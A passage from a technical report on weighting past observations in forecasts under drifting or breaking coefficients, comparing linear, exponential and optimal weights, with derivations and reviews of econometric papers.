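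Donker van Heel and Shephard also use hyperbolic weights, which are proportional to 1/(age + a) for a positive constant a. These weights fall most steeply across the most recent observations. With a = 1, the newest observation counts twice as much as the next, while the weights of observations 50 and 51 periods old differ by only 2%. Another option in their paper is to mix several exponential schemes, with half-lives such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 periods, to combine a quick response with a long memory.

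At equal variance, the choice of shape changes the MSFE by about 2% in the first row of the table and by less than 1% in the others. Changing the effective sample size has a much larger effect. Linear weights within a rolling window of 51 observations have an effective sample size of 38.6, about the same as exponential weights at γ = 0.95. Ten observations after a jump of one standard deviation, their relative MSFE is 0.795, compared with 0.918 for linear weights on the full sample and 0.759 for exponential weights. The effective sample size therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between full-sample linear weights and exponential weights, and the shape for the rest.

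All these figures are for a mean, and they are only a rough guide for a regression whose predictors change in spread.

### A comparison on simulated volatility

*Nonparametric GARCH* (Deng, Shen and Chan, 2026) compares linear, exponential and window weights directly. A GARCH model forecasts the variance of a financial return from past squared returns and past variances. Deng and colleagues replace its usual formula with a neural network. Because nobody observes the variance, they start with rough estimates of it, fit the network to squared returns by weighted least squares, use the fit to update the estimates, and repeat.

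They describe linear weights as a "mild extension of equal weighting", and their theory treats them that way. If the relationship is stable, the average squared error of the estimated variances is at most of order

s^(−2β/(p+q+2β))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here β measures how smooth the true relationship is, p and q are the numbers of lagged returns and lagged variances in it, and s is what Deng and colleagues call the effective estimation length. For both equal and linear weights, s is the full number of usable observations. For exponential weights it is proportional to the half-life, and for a rolling window it is the window length. This agrees with the calculations above, since a result about rates ignores constants such as ¾.

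The simulations changed the variance process gradually. In one design its overall level rose, in another the effects of positive and negative returns changed, and a third combined both. Each sample had 4,000 observations: the first 1,200 from the old process, the next 2,400 from the transition and the last 400 from the new process. The fitted network then forecast the variance over the next 2,000 periods.

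The table gives each scheme's median error over 50 simulated series, divided by the median for equal weights. The two error measures are the squared error of the variance forecast and QLIKE, a loss function that penalises underestimating the variance more heavily than overestimating it.

| What changed | Squared error, linear | Squared error, exponential | Squared error, window | QLIKE, linear | QLIKE, exponential | QLIKE, window |
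|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Return effects | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

In all six comparisons, exponential weights beat linear weights, which beat equal weights. The window did best in four of them. The ranking largely follows how much weight each scheme puts on recent observations. With a half-life of 20% of the sample and a window of 30%, the effective sample sizes are about 3,000 for linear weights, 2,200 for exponential weights and 1,200 for the window. The last 400 observations get 19% of the total weight under the linear scheme, 30% under the exponential scheme and 33% under the window.

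The comparison was not quite even, however, because Deng and colleagues chose the half-life and window length by testing them on 20 other series from the same three designs, while linear weights had nothing to tune. Exponential weights beat linear ones by only 3% to 5% in squared error, which is small compared with the variation between simulated series. These percentages are also larger than the differences in relative MSFE would be, because the errors are measured against the true variance and so exclude the unavoidable noise in returns.

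Their tests on real data leave out linear weights. For eight US stocks, they fitted the models to daily returns from 2016 to 2023 and forecast the next day's variance throughout 2024 and 2025. Exponential weights had the lowest average squared error of all the methods, though it was only about 0.1% lower than that of equal weights, which had the lowest average QLIKE. Neither was consistently better in further tests with option prices and five-minute returns.

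### Other uses of the word "exponential"

*Extraction of informative statistical features in the problem of forecasting time series* (Korolev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) defines linear weights in the usual way, but its "exponential" weights are proportional to 1 − p^j, where j is the observation's position counted from the oldest and 0 ≤ p < 1. These weights rise quickly among the oldest observations and then level off towards the present. With 100 observations and p = 0.95, the unscaled weight is 0.05 for the oldest, 0.92 for the fiftieth and 0.99 for the newest.

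Setting p = 0 gives equal weights, and as p approaches 1 the weights approach linear ones, because 1 − p^j is then roughly j(1 − p). No value of p discounts old observations faster than linear weights. At p = 0.95 the effective sample size is 92, and ten observations after a break, pre-break data still carry 0.878 of the total weight. For a jump of one standard deviation, the relative MSFE is 0.979, compared with 0.759 for ordinary exponential weights with γ = 0.95.

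Korolev and colleagues forecast minute-by-minute spacecraft measurements of the magnetic field between the Sun and the Earth in 2020, and conclude that linear weighting works best. Their results do not show that linear weights beat geometrically decaying ones. Their method also uses the weights differently, to help fit a probability distribution to recent changes in the series. The fitted distribution then supplies extra predictors for an autoregression. On the unsmoothed data, an ordinary AR(1) had the lowest root mean squared error for windows of up to 200 minutes, and methods using linear weights had the lowest for windows of 1,080 minutes or more.

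Korolev and colleagues also suggest power weights, proportional to j^α, which are linear when α = 1. They estimate α from how fast the average squared change in the series grows with the time between observations. For a random walk, the average squared change is proportional to that time, so α = 1. In a long sample, power weights have a pre-break share of about b^(α+1) and an effective sample size of about T(2α+1)/(α+1)². A larger α shifts weight toward recent observations, but for any fixed α the effective sample size still grows in proportion to T.

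"Linear" and "exponential" can also describe weights on competing models instead of past observations. In *Sequential model aggregation for production forecasting* (2018), "linear weights" are weights on several models' forecasts that may be negative and need not sum to one. Its "exponentially weighted average" uses non-negative weights that sum to one and favour the models that have been most accurate. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) uses the same term for combining forecasts of Singapore's GDP growth. This method can combine models that were all estimated with equal weights on past observations.

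Some methods involve both meanings. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* includes a scheme in which a model's weight falls exponentially with its total squared error over the past 24 months. The formula divides that total by an estimate of the model's error variance, and this estimate uses time-decaying weights with a span of 20. The loss function in *Low Rank Forecasting* (2021) has two half-lives, one for reducing the weight on older data, as in this report, and one for reducing the weight on forecasts further ahead.

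## Which weights are best when coefficients drift, and which when they jump?

Pesaran and colleagues look for the weights that minimise the MSFE under each kind of change. If the mean drifts, the best weights are close to exponential. If it jumps at a known date, the best weights take two levels, one for each regime. If the date is unknown, Pesaran and colleagues average the two-level weights over all possible dates, which gives a curve that starts out linear and steepens towards the present.

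### A mean that drifts

Suppose y_t = c_t + ε_t, where the mean c_t follows a random walk, c_t = c_{t−1} + u_t. Let δ be the standard deviation of the steps u divided by that of the noise ε. With δ = 0.1, the mean typically moves by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation in one period, and by about that full standard deviation over 100 periods.

The change from one observation to the next is

y_t − y_{t−1} = u_t + ε_t − ε_{t−1}

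In units of the noise variance, these changes have a variance of 2 + δ². Neighbouring changes share one noise term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −1, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. A first-order moving average, ξ_t − γξ_{t−1}, has the same pattern if ξ_t is an unpredictable error and γ satisfies

γ/(1 + γ²) = 1/(2 + δ²)

This rearranges to γ² − (2 + δ²)γ + 1 = 0, and the solution below 1 is

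**γ = 1 + δ²/2 − δ√(1 + δ²/4)**

The next outcome is therefore y_T + ξ_{T+1} − γξ_T. Nobody can predict ξ_{T+1}, so the best forecast is y_T − γξ_T. With a long history, ξ_T is simply the latest forecast error, y_T − ŷ_T. Substituting it gives

ŷ_{T+1} = (1−γ)y_T + γŷ_T

which is exponential smoothing with decay factor γ. At δ = 0.1, γ is 0.905 and the half-life is about seven periods.

The best effective sample size is √(1 + 4/δ²), or about 2/δ, so it roughly doubles when the drift is half as fast. In Brock and Nagler's bound, it grows less as drift slows, in proportion to κ^(−2/3), because the bound allows every step to go in the same direction. The steps of a random walk partly cancel, so old data stay useful for longer.

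To compare other schemes, write s_t for the total weight on the first t observations. A step in the mean just after observation t makes all of those observations outdated, so it enters the forecast error multiplied by s_t. The steps are independent, which gives

**scaled MSFE = 1 + δ²Σs_t² + Σw_t²**

The sum Σs_t² is about T/3 for equal weights and T/5 for linear weights. Linear weights therefore remove about 40% of the error that drift causes under equal weights, whatever the speed of the drift, but the rest still grows with sample length. With exponential weights and the right γ, the scaled MSFE levels off at 1/γ. The relative MSFEs below are for 100 observations.

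| Drift δ | Best γ | Half-life | Effective sample size, long sample | Relative MSFE, linear | Relative MSFE, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 34.7 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 13.9 | 40 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 6.9 | 20 | 0.904 | 0.820 |
| 0.2 | 0.819 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.777 | 0.517 |

Decay factors of 0.95 to 0.99, which are common in practice, thus suit a mean that moves by only 1% to 5% of the noise's standard deviation per period.

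δ has two definitions in the paper. The derivation divides the drift by the noise, as this report does, but the description of the simulations and a table note divide the noise by the drift. For γ = 0.95, the text therefore lists δ as 19.494 instead of 0.051. Entering 19.494 into the formula gives a γ of about 0.003, which puts nearly all the weight on the latest observation.

### How close are exponential weights to the best ones?

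In the December 2011 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues wrote that their approach "recovers" exponential smoothing weights when coefficients drift. The final version says "largely recovers" and adds that the approximation could be poor when the sample is short and γ is close to 1.

The exact weights show how much this matters. Solving the minimisation problem for a sample of T observations gives weights proportional to

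γ^(T−t) + γ^(T+t−1)

The first term is the usual exponential weight. The second is the part of the exponential curve that would extend past the start of the sample, folded back onto it. It is negligible for recent observations but nearly doubles the weight of the oldest one.

With δ = 0.02 and only 50 observations, the scaled MSFE is 1.0265 for the exact weights, 1.0269 for equal weights and 1.0270 for exponential weights with the theoretically correct γ. The qualification in the final paper is therefore right, but exponential weights are only about 0.05% worse than the exact weights, and 0.02% worse with 100 observations.

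One error remains in the final version, which prints the weights for infinitely fast drift in reverse order, with all the weight on the oldest observation. The *Web supplement to Pesaran, Pick, Pranovich (2012)* derives the correct result, which puts all the weight on the newest.

More importantly, these formulas apply only to a mean. Pesaran and colleagues have no closed-form solution for drifting coefficients on predictors that vary over time. It is reasonable to extend exponential weights to such a regression, but the result for a mean does not prove that they are best there.

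### One jump at a known date

Suppose the mean jumps once and the forecaster knows when. The scaled MSFE is again 1 + λ²s² + Σw_t², where s is the share of the total weight on observations before the break. For any given s, equal weights within each regime minimize Σw_t². The best weights therefore take one value before the break and another after it, and only s remains to be chosen.

With T_b old observations and d new ones, the quantity to minimise is

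λ²s² + s²/T_b + (1−s)²/d

Setting its derivative with respect to s to zero and dividing the two shares by the numbers of observations gives

**weight on an old observation = weight on a new observation / (1 + T_bλ²)**

If the jump is finite, the best weights always give the old observations some weight. Raising s slightly above 0 adds a squared bias proportional to s², but it reduces the variance by a larger amount, proportional to s.

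The formula also shows that all T_b old observations together contribute as much as T_b/(1 + T_bλ²) new ones, which is always less than 1/λ². After a jump of half a standard deviation, the old data therefore contribute no more than four new observations would, however many old observations there are. The minimum scaled MSFE is 1 plus the reciprocal of the total number of observations, with the old ones counted as their equivalent in new ones.

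Pesaran and Timmermann's optimal window handles the same problem with weights of one and zero. Its best length is

d / (1 − 1/(2λ²d))

as long as this does not exceed the sample. For smaller jumps, with λ² below T/(2T_bd), the best window is the full sample. The table compares the two methods with using post-break data only, again with 90 old observations and ten new ones.

| Break size λ | Worth of the 90 old observations, in new ones | Best pre-break share | Relative MSFE, optimal weights | Relative MSFE, optimal window | Relative MSFE, post-break only |
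|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.6 | 0.576 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.037 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.277 | 0.884 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.090 | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.259 |

(Pesaran and colleagues print 0.600 for the optimal weights at λ = 1.)

For a jump of one standard deviation or more, the choice among the three methods hardly matters. The optimal window there is 10.5 observations long, and rounding it to 11 removes most of its small advantage. The optimal weights are more useful for small jumps, where they beat both alternatives by a percent or more. Exponential weights with γ = 0.95 had a relative MSFE of 0.759 at λ = 1, so knowing the date of a large jump helps much more than choosing a good smooth weighting curve.

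Small jumps, however, are the ones whose date and size are hardest to estimate. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows both exactly.

### Jumps in regression coefficients

In a regression, a quantity φ takes the place of λ:

φ = [x_{T+1}′(β₁ − β₂)/σ] / √(x_{T+1}′Ω⁻¹x_{T+1})

Here β₁ and β₂ are the old and new coefficients, σ is the standard deviation of the new errors and Ω is the long-run average of x_tx_t′. The numerator is how much the break changes the forecast. The denominator measures how sensitive the forecast is to estimation error, and is larger when the predictors are far from their usual values. If the standard deviation of the errors also changes, and q is again the ratio of old to new, an old observation gets 1/(q² + T_bφ²) times the weight of a new one.

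These weights depend on the predictors' current values. In one example, the model has a constant and one predictor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 90 observations, the slope changes by half the error's standard deviation, while the constant and the error variance stay the same.

If the predictor's current value is 0, the break has no effect on the forecast and equal weights are best. If it is 1, φ² is 0.125 and a new observation should count about 12 times as much as an old one. If it is 2, a new observation should count 19 times as much. The best weights therefore change from one forecast to the next, whereas linear weights and exponential weights with a fixed γ do not depend on the predictors' current values.

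The formula is an approximation for a large sample with relatively few observations after the break. In a small sample with several predictors, the best weights can vary within a regime, and the forecaster has to find them numerically. The derivation also requires exogenous predictors, which past errors do not affect, so it does not cover autoregressions.

### Two jumps

With two jumps there are two old regimes, and each can bias the forecast. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the differences between their means and the current mean, in standard deviations of the noise, and let s₁ and s₂ be their shares of the weight. Then

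scaled MSFE = 1 + (s₁λ₁ + s₂λ₂)² + Σw_t²

If λ₁ and λ₂ have opposite signs, the two biases can cancel. The forecaster can then use many old observations to reduce the variance without adding much bias.

Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations. In the first regime the mean was half a standard deviation below its current level, and in the second it was one and a half above. Their formulas give these weights:

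| Regime | Observations | Mean relative to now | Weight per observation | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | −0.5 | 0.0136 | 0.407 |
| Second | 30 | +1.5 | 0.0046 | 0.139 |
| Current | 40 | 0 | 0.0113 | 0.454 |

The oldest observations get the highest weight because the first regime has the smaller bias and needs more weight to offset the second. The total bias is −0.5 × 0.407 + 1.5 × 0.139, which is almost zero. The scaled MSFE is 1.011, compared with 1.025 for the current regime alone and 1.100 for equal weights.

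This improvement depends on knowing the sizes of the jumps. If the first regime's mean had equaled the current one, nothing would offset the bias from the second regime. The same weights would then have a scaled MSFE of 1.055, which is worse than discarding all the old data.

Weights can be negative. Suppose the mean was two standard deviations above its current level in the first regime and one above it in the second. With the same regime lengths, each observation in the first regime gets a weight of −0.004. Both earlier regimes bias the forecast upward, so only a negative weight on the first can offset the bias from the second. In effect, the forecast extrapolates the fall in the mean.

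If the first regime's mean equals the current regime's, its observations should get the same weight as current ones, however old they are. No scheme that discounts purely by age can assign these weights.

### A jump at an unknown date

Forecasters rarely know when a break happened. Pesaran and colleagues therefore average the optimal weights over all possible dates, treating each as equally likely, and call the result robust optimal weights.

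In a large sample with a break of fixed size, an old observation's weight is close to zero. If the break came after a fraction b of the sample, each later observation gets a weight of about 1/(T(1−b)). An observation at position t gets this weight only if the break came before it, so its average weight is

(1/T) ∫₀^{t/T} db/(1−b) = −log(1 − t/T)/T

with log the natural logarithm. The formula is infinite at t = T, so Pesaran and colleagues give the newest observation the same weight as the one before it. They then rescale all the weights to sum to one.

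A forecaster gets the same curve by estimating a mean over every window length, from one observation to the full sample, and averaging the forecasts. Each window length corresponds to a guess about when the last break happened.

Expanding the logarithm shows how robust optimal weights relate to linear weights:

−log(1 − t/T) = t/T + (t/T)²/2 + (t/T)³/3 + …

The first term is the linear weight. In a long sample it makes up half of the total weight. The higher powers make up the other half, which falls mostly on recent observations, so linear weights are a flatter version of the robust optimal weights. The two curves have almost the same shape at the start of the sample, where the higher powers are negligible.

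The integral of log²(1−a) from 0 to 1 is 2, so Σw_t² is about 2/T and the effective sample size is about T/2, compared with ¾T for linear weights. The share of the weight on pre-break observations is about b + (1−b)log(1−b), where b is the fraction of observations before the break. The next table compares the schemes for 100 observations, ten of them after the break.

| Scheme | Effective sample size | Pre-break share | Relative MSFE, no break | Relative MSFE, λ = 0.5 | Relative MSFE, λ = 1 |
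|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75 | 0.811 | 1.003 | 0.971 | 0.918 |
| Robust optimal | 51 | 0.672 | 1.009 | 0.934 | 0.808 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 38 | 0.596 | 1.016 | 0.919 | 0.759 |
| Robust optimal, break between 75% and 98% of the sample | 15 | 0.259 | 1.056 | 0.893 | 0.623 |

The last row uses weights for a forecaster who knows roughly when the break happened. They are zero before the earliest possible break date, rise logarithmically until the latest possible date, and stay constant after that. A confidence interval from a break test could supply the two dates. At λ = 1, these weights bring the relative MSFE close to 0.599, the value attainable when the exact date is known. But if no break has happened, they raise the MSFE by nearly 6%.

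Like linear weights, robust optimal weights respond slowly to a recent break in a long sample. When 990 observations precede a jump of one standard deviation and ten follow it, robust optimal weights reduce the MSFE by only about 4%, compared with 30% for exponential weights with γ = 0.95.

Robust optimal weights also need a larger jump to beat equal weights if the break came early. With 100 observations, a jump of about 0.16 standard deviations is enough if the break came after observation 90, but the jump must be about 1.0 standard deviations if the break came after observation 10. Only 10 observations are outdated in the second case, so equal weights cause little bias.

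### Does the size of the break matter?

The main term of the robust optimal weights doesn't depend on the size of the break. Pesaran and colleagues show that the size affects only terms smaller by a factor of about 1/T, and they conclude that dating a break correctly generally matters more than estimating its size.

This holds for large samples and clear breaks. The web supplement gives the next term, which lowers the newest observation's weight by 1/(Tφ²), and suggests setting φ² to 1/2 or 1 in practice. At T = 100 and φ = 0.25, this term would subtract 0.16 from a weight of only 0.047, making it negative, so the expansion is unreliable for a break this small. In the earlier table with a known break date, a jump of this size left more than half the weight on the old regime, whereas the large-sample formula leaves none.

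Averaging the weights also differs from minimising the average forecast error. Suppose that the jump has size λ and is equally likely to follow any of the first T−1 observations. The pre-break share is s_t if the jump comes just after observation t, so averaging the scaled MSFE over all dates gives

1 + (λ²/(T−1)) Σs_t² + Σw_t²

with the first sum running to T−1. Apart from a constant, this is the formula for drift, with δ² = λ²/(T−1). The same weights therefore minimise both. If the forecaster knows nothing about the date of a jump and wants the lowest average MSFE, the best weights are almost exactly exponential, just as they are for drift. For 100 observations and a jump of one standard deviation, δ is about 0.1 and γ about 0.904.

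The next table gives the average scaled MSFE over all possible dates, for 100 observations.

| Break size λ | Equal | Linear | Robust optimal | Exponential, best γ | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.031 | 1.026 | 1.027 | 1.025 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 1.093 | 1.063 | 1.051 | 1.049 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 1.342 | 1.211 | 1.147 | 1.096 | 0.904 |

For the two smaller jumps, the average MSFE of robust optimal weights is within about 0.2% of the best exponential scheme's, even though robust optimal weights require no estimate of the jump's size and have no parameter to tune. At λ = 1, it is nearly 5% higher. Linear weights are slightly better than robust optimal weights at λ = 0.25 and clearly worse at λ = 1.

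Pesaran and colleagues instead choose γ to make exponential weights as close as possible to the averaged optimal weights. They conclude that the fitted exponential weights generally put too little weight on the most recent observations. But the averaged weights do not minimise the average MSFE, so a poor match to them does not show that exponential weights forecast poorly.

All these averages assume that there was exactly one break and that every date is equally likely. Pesaran and colleagues also average numerically over two break dates and over jump sizes between −2 and 2. Assuming a second break changes the shape of the weight curve. The most recent observations still get the most weight, but the earliest get more than those in the middle, because their bias might offset that of a later regime.

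### Choosing the regime weights from the data

Other methods also give each regime its own weight but choose the weights differently. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, set the latest regime's weight to 1 and choose one weight for each earlier regime. They note that Pesaran and Timmermann's window must either include or exclude each old observation, and that a window starting in the middle of a regime treats observations from that regime differently. Their method uses weights that can vary continuously instead of a starting date.

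Anatolyev and Kitov derive the bias and variance of the weighted estimator given the observed predictor values, then choose the weights that minimise the predicted squared error for the next period. For a mean with one break, this gives the same ratio, 1/(1 + T_bλ²). However, they impose constant weights within each regime, while Pesaran and colleagues show when constant weights are optimal.

Because the formulas use the observed predictors, they don't need the large-sample approximation. But they treat the break dates as known and the predictors as exogenous. The forecaster also has to estimate how much the coefficients changed, or use a cross-validated version of the method that Anatolyev and Kitov describe.

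Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah (2022), in *Forecasting under Structural Breaks Using Improved Weighted Estimation*, first estimate the break date, then give post-break observations a weight of 1 and pre-break observations a common weight α between 0 and 1. To choose α, they leave out one post-break observation at a time, fit the model to all other observations and predict the one left out. They use the α with the lowest average squared error, so they don't need to estimate the size of the break.

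Their estimator matches that of Pesaran and colleagues when the relative weight on old data equals 1/(q² + T_bφ²). But cross-validation finds a weight that works well on average for the predictor values seen since the break, while φ depends on the predictor values in the period being forecast. Cross-validation can therefore give old data too much weight when the break has an unusually large effect on the forecast.

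Lee and colleagues prove that, for a known break date, choosing α by cross-validation eventually performs as well as using the best possible α. The proof assumes that the lowest achievable expected loss increases without limit as the sample grows. In a model with k coefficients, however, using only post-break data gives an expected loss of k, whatever the sample size. The assumption can therefore hold only if the forecaster excludes values of α close to zero, which work best after a large break in a long sample.

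Lee and colleagues test the method in simulations with estimated break dates. In one set, each series has 100 observations and five predictors, and all five coefficients change by the same amount after observation 80. The standard deviation of the errors is half as large before the break as after it, which makes the old data more useful. They report forecast errors relative to those of the post-break forecast, and the table converts them to relative MSFEs.

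| Change in each coefficient | Cross-validated weight | Optimal weights, estimated break | Post-break data only | Optimal weights, true break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Cross-validation does slightly better than estimating the break's size and using it in the optimal-weight formula. For the smallest change, equal weights beat every method that has to estimate the break. The last column shows the gain from knowing the true date and sizes. At a change of 0.3, optimal weights reduce the MSFE by 17% when these are known, but by only 7% when the break has to be estimated.

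Lee and colleagues also forecast the return on US stocks in excess of Treasury bills, using quarterly data from 1950 to 2018 and six predictors. At horizons of one to four quarters, forecasts with cross-validated weights had a significantly lower MSFE than forecasts from post-break data alone, but forecasts with optimal weights and estimated breaks did not. The tests compared each method with the post-break forecast, so they do not establish a significant improvement over equal weights.

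## What is special about weighting when the predictors are the series' own past values?

Most of the formulas so far apply to a mean or to exogenous predictors. In an autoregression, each outcome becomes a predictor one period later, so past errors affect the predictors too. This matters for weighting in two main ways. After a shift in the mean, the estimated lag coefficient rises, which corrects part of the forecast error even with equal weights. In small samples, the estimate tends to be too low, and discounting old data increases this bias.

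### Past errors in the predictors

Take an AR(1) with a constant. Write x_t for the predictor y_{t−1} and x̄ for its weighted mean. If the coefficients have not changed, the estimation error is

φ̂ − φ = Σw_t(x_t − x̄)ε_t / Σw_t(x_t − x̄)²

With fixed predictors, the noise term in φ̂ is linear in the errors and averages zero. In an autoregression, each x_t contains all the errors before it, so errors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of that term. The forecast then multiplies φ̂ by the latest value, which contains the same errors, so the squared forecast error no longer splits neatly into the squared bias and variance of the earlier formulas.

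In an autoregression, adding data from before a break sometimes reduces both the bias and the variance of the estimates, because estimates from post-break data alone are already biased. In Pesaran and Timmermann's analysis of exogenous predictors, post-break data give unbiased estimates, so adding older data lowers the variance but can only increase the bias.

### Self-correction after a level shift

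Suppose the mean of an AR(1) shifts by D after a fraction b of a long sample, while φ and the error variance stay the same. Let v be the variance of the series around its current mean. The shift adds b(1−b)D² to the variance around the full-sample mean. It adds the same amount to the covariance between neighbouring values, because nearly every neighbouring pair lies on the same side of the break. With equal weights, the estimate therefore tends towards

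**φ̃ = (φv + b(1−b)D²) / (v + b(1−b)D²)**

The value φ̃ is higher than φ because a series that stays below its overall mean for years and then above it looks persistent, even if it returns quickly to its mean within each regime. The excess, φ̃ − φ, is false persistence.

False persistence makes the forecast follow recent values more closely, and those values already reflect the new mean. So although the full-sample mean is off by bD, the forecast is off by only bD(1 − φ̃) on average.

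With φ = 0.5, v = 1, D = 2 and the break halfway through the sample, the estimate tends to 0.75 and the average miss is 0.25, compared with 1 for a constant-only forecast. An autoregression with the correct coefficient of 0.5 would halve the constant-only miss to 0.5, and false persistence halves it again. If the break comes after 90% of the sample, the average miss is 0.66, compared with 1.8 for the constant-only forecast.

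If the weights change slowly from one observation to the next, the same formula holds with the pre-break share s in place of b. The table uses this formula for the break at 90% of the sample, ignoring estimation variance.

| Pre-break share | Estimate of φ | Average miss, AR(1) | Average miss, constant only | MSFE, AR(1) | MSFE, constant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (equal weights) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.80 | 1.21 | 4.24 |
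| 0.81 (linear weights) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 3.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Weighting reduces the MSFE less in the autoregression than in the constant-only model. Reducing the pre-break share from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the MSFE by 27% in the autoregression, compared with 53% in the constant-only model. Linear weights lower it by about 14% in both models, but the absolute reduction is much smaller in the autoregression.

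Discounting can also increase false persistence. The product s(1−s) is largest when the two regimes have equal weight, so the estimate of φ moves further from 0.5 before it comes back. The forecast then responds too strongly to temporary movements, which adds (φ̃ − φ)²v to the MSFE. At a pre-break share of 0.5, this term is as large as the squared average miss.

Self-correction limits the forecast error from very large shifts. As D grows, φ̃ approaches 1 and the forecast approaches the latest value. In this example, the MSFE approaches 1.0, while the error of a constant-only forecast grows without limit.

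The correction weakens at longer horizons. When a forecaster applies the fitted equation repeatedly to reach h periods ahead, the average miss is bD(1 − φ̃^h). For the break halfway through the sample, the miss rises from 0.25 one period ahead to 0.68 four periods ahead, and approaches 1 as the horizon lengthens. Removing outdated data is therefore more valuable for longer forecasts.

### Adding lags

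Demetrescu and Hassler (2013), in *(When) Do Long Autoregressions Account for Changes in Parameters?*, derive the limit for a model with many lags. With one lag, their formula reduces to the one above. As the number of lags grows with the sample, each coefficient approaches its true value, but the small excesses add up and bring the sum of the coefficients to 1. The forecast then approaches the one that someone who knew the new mean would make.

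The simplest case is a series with no dependence apart from the shift in its mean. With p lags, each coefficient tends to about 1/p, so the forecast is roughly a rolling mean of the last p values. The lag coefficients therefore discount older observations, even though the estimation weights all observations equally.

Demetrescu and Hassler prove this for several breaks and for means that move smoothly between them, if the number of lags grows slowly enough. They also simulated samples of 50 to 2,000 observations, choosing the lags with a standard information criterion. When the mean shifted by 0.2 error standard deviations, the forecasts were close to the ideal ones except in the smaller samples. When it shifted by one standard deviation, longer samples were needed to get this close.

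More lags also mean more coefficients to estimate. Extending the earlier AR(1) result to a stable AR(p) with a constant gives an MSFE of approximately

σ²(1 + (p + 1)Σw_t²)

so each extra lag costs about σ² divided by the effective sample size. In the earlier example, where discounting cut the effective sample size from 300 to 39, the increase in MSFE grows from about 4% with one lag to 11% with four and 28% with twelve. The approximation probably understates the last figure, because it leaves only three effective observations per coefficient.

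The next table combines both effects for the example with φ = 0.5, v = 1, D = 2 and a break halfway through. It shows the expected increase over the unavoidable error variance of 0.75.

| Model and weights | Sum of lag coefficients | Due to the shift, T = 100 | Due to estimation, T = 100 | Total, T = 100 | Total, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lag, equal | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
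| 4 lags, equal | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.121 | 0.087 |
| 12 lags, equal | 0.91 | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| 1 lag, exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.60 (0.50 at T = 1,000) | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.038 |

With 100 observations, twelve lags are no better than one, because the error from estimating more coefficients cancels the benefit. With 1,000, they reduce the extra error by more than half. Exponential weights with one lag do best in both samples, but half of each sample comes from after the break, so these weights have plenty of relevant data to use.

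The extra squared error from estimation also accumulates differently over time. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) shows that under equal weights, the total after T periods is about pσ² log T for a stable AR(p) without a constant. The total is about (p+1)σ² log T if the series contains a unit root, meaning that shocks have permanent effects, and (p−1)σ² log T if the forecaster imposes the unit root by modelling changes. With a fixed decay factor, the extra error per period stops falling, so the total grows in proportion to T. For a stable AR(1) at γ = 0.95, it reaches about 26σ² after 1,000 periods, compared with 7σ² for equal weights.

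A shift in the mean pushes the coefficients towards a sum of 1, but imposing that sum (a unit root) by modelling changes in the series instead of its levels can be risky. In the same paper's simulations, imposing too many unit roots made long-term forecasts much worse.

### Breaks in the lag coefficients

Extra lags do not solve the problem if the lag coefficients themselves break. Suppose an AR(1) with a constant mean has coefficient φ₁ and series variance v₁ before the break, and φ₂ and v₂ after it. The one-lag version of Demetrescu and Hassler's result, with b replaced by the pre-break share, gives

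φ̃ = (s v₁φ₁ + (1−s)v₂φ₂) / (s v₁ + (1−s)v₂)

Each regime influences the estimate in proportion to its weight times the variance of the series in that regime. When the error variance is constant, a more persistent regime has a higher series variance and so has more influence. Large old values dominated the estimate in the seven-number example for the same reason.

Suppose the coefficient is 0.9 in one half of the sample and 0.3 in the other. Equal weights give an estimate of 0.80, whichever half came first. If the coefficient has risen to 0.9, this estimate is fairly accurate, and linear weights lower the MSFE by about 5%. If the coefficient has fallen to 0.3, the estimate is far off, and linear weights lower the MSFE by about 10%. These large-sample figures again leave out estimation variance.

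Demetrescu and Hassler simulated breaks from an AR(1) to independent noise and found that larger samples did not remove the extra forecast error. The error was larger when the break came after 70% of the sample than after 30%. They conclude that earlier favourable results for long autoregressions under changing persistence, obtained with 200 observations, do not carry over to larger samples.

### The downward bias of the lag coefficient

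The estimate of φ is biased even if nothing changes, and the expression for φ̂ − φ at the start of this section shows why.

One part of the bias comes from estimating the mean. A unit error at time t raises the following predictors by 1, φ, φ² and so on, or 1/(1−φ) in total. This raises their estimated mean x̄, so the products (x_t − x̄)ε_t are negative on average. If the weights change little over the stretch that one error affects, the numerator averages −σ²Σw_t²/(1−φ). Dividing by the series variance, v = σ²/(1−φ²), gives −(1+φ)Σw_t².

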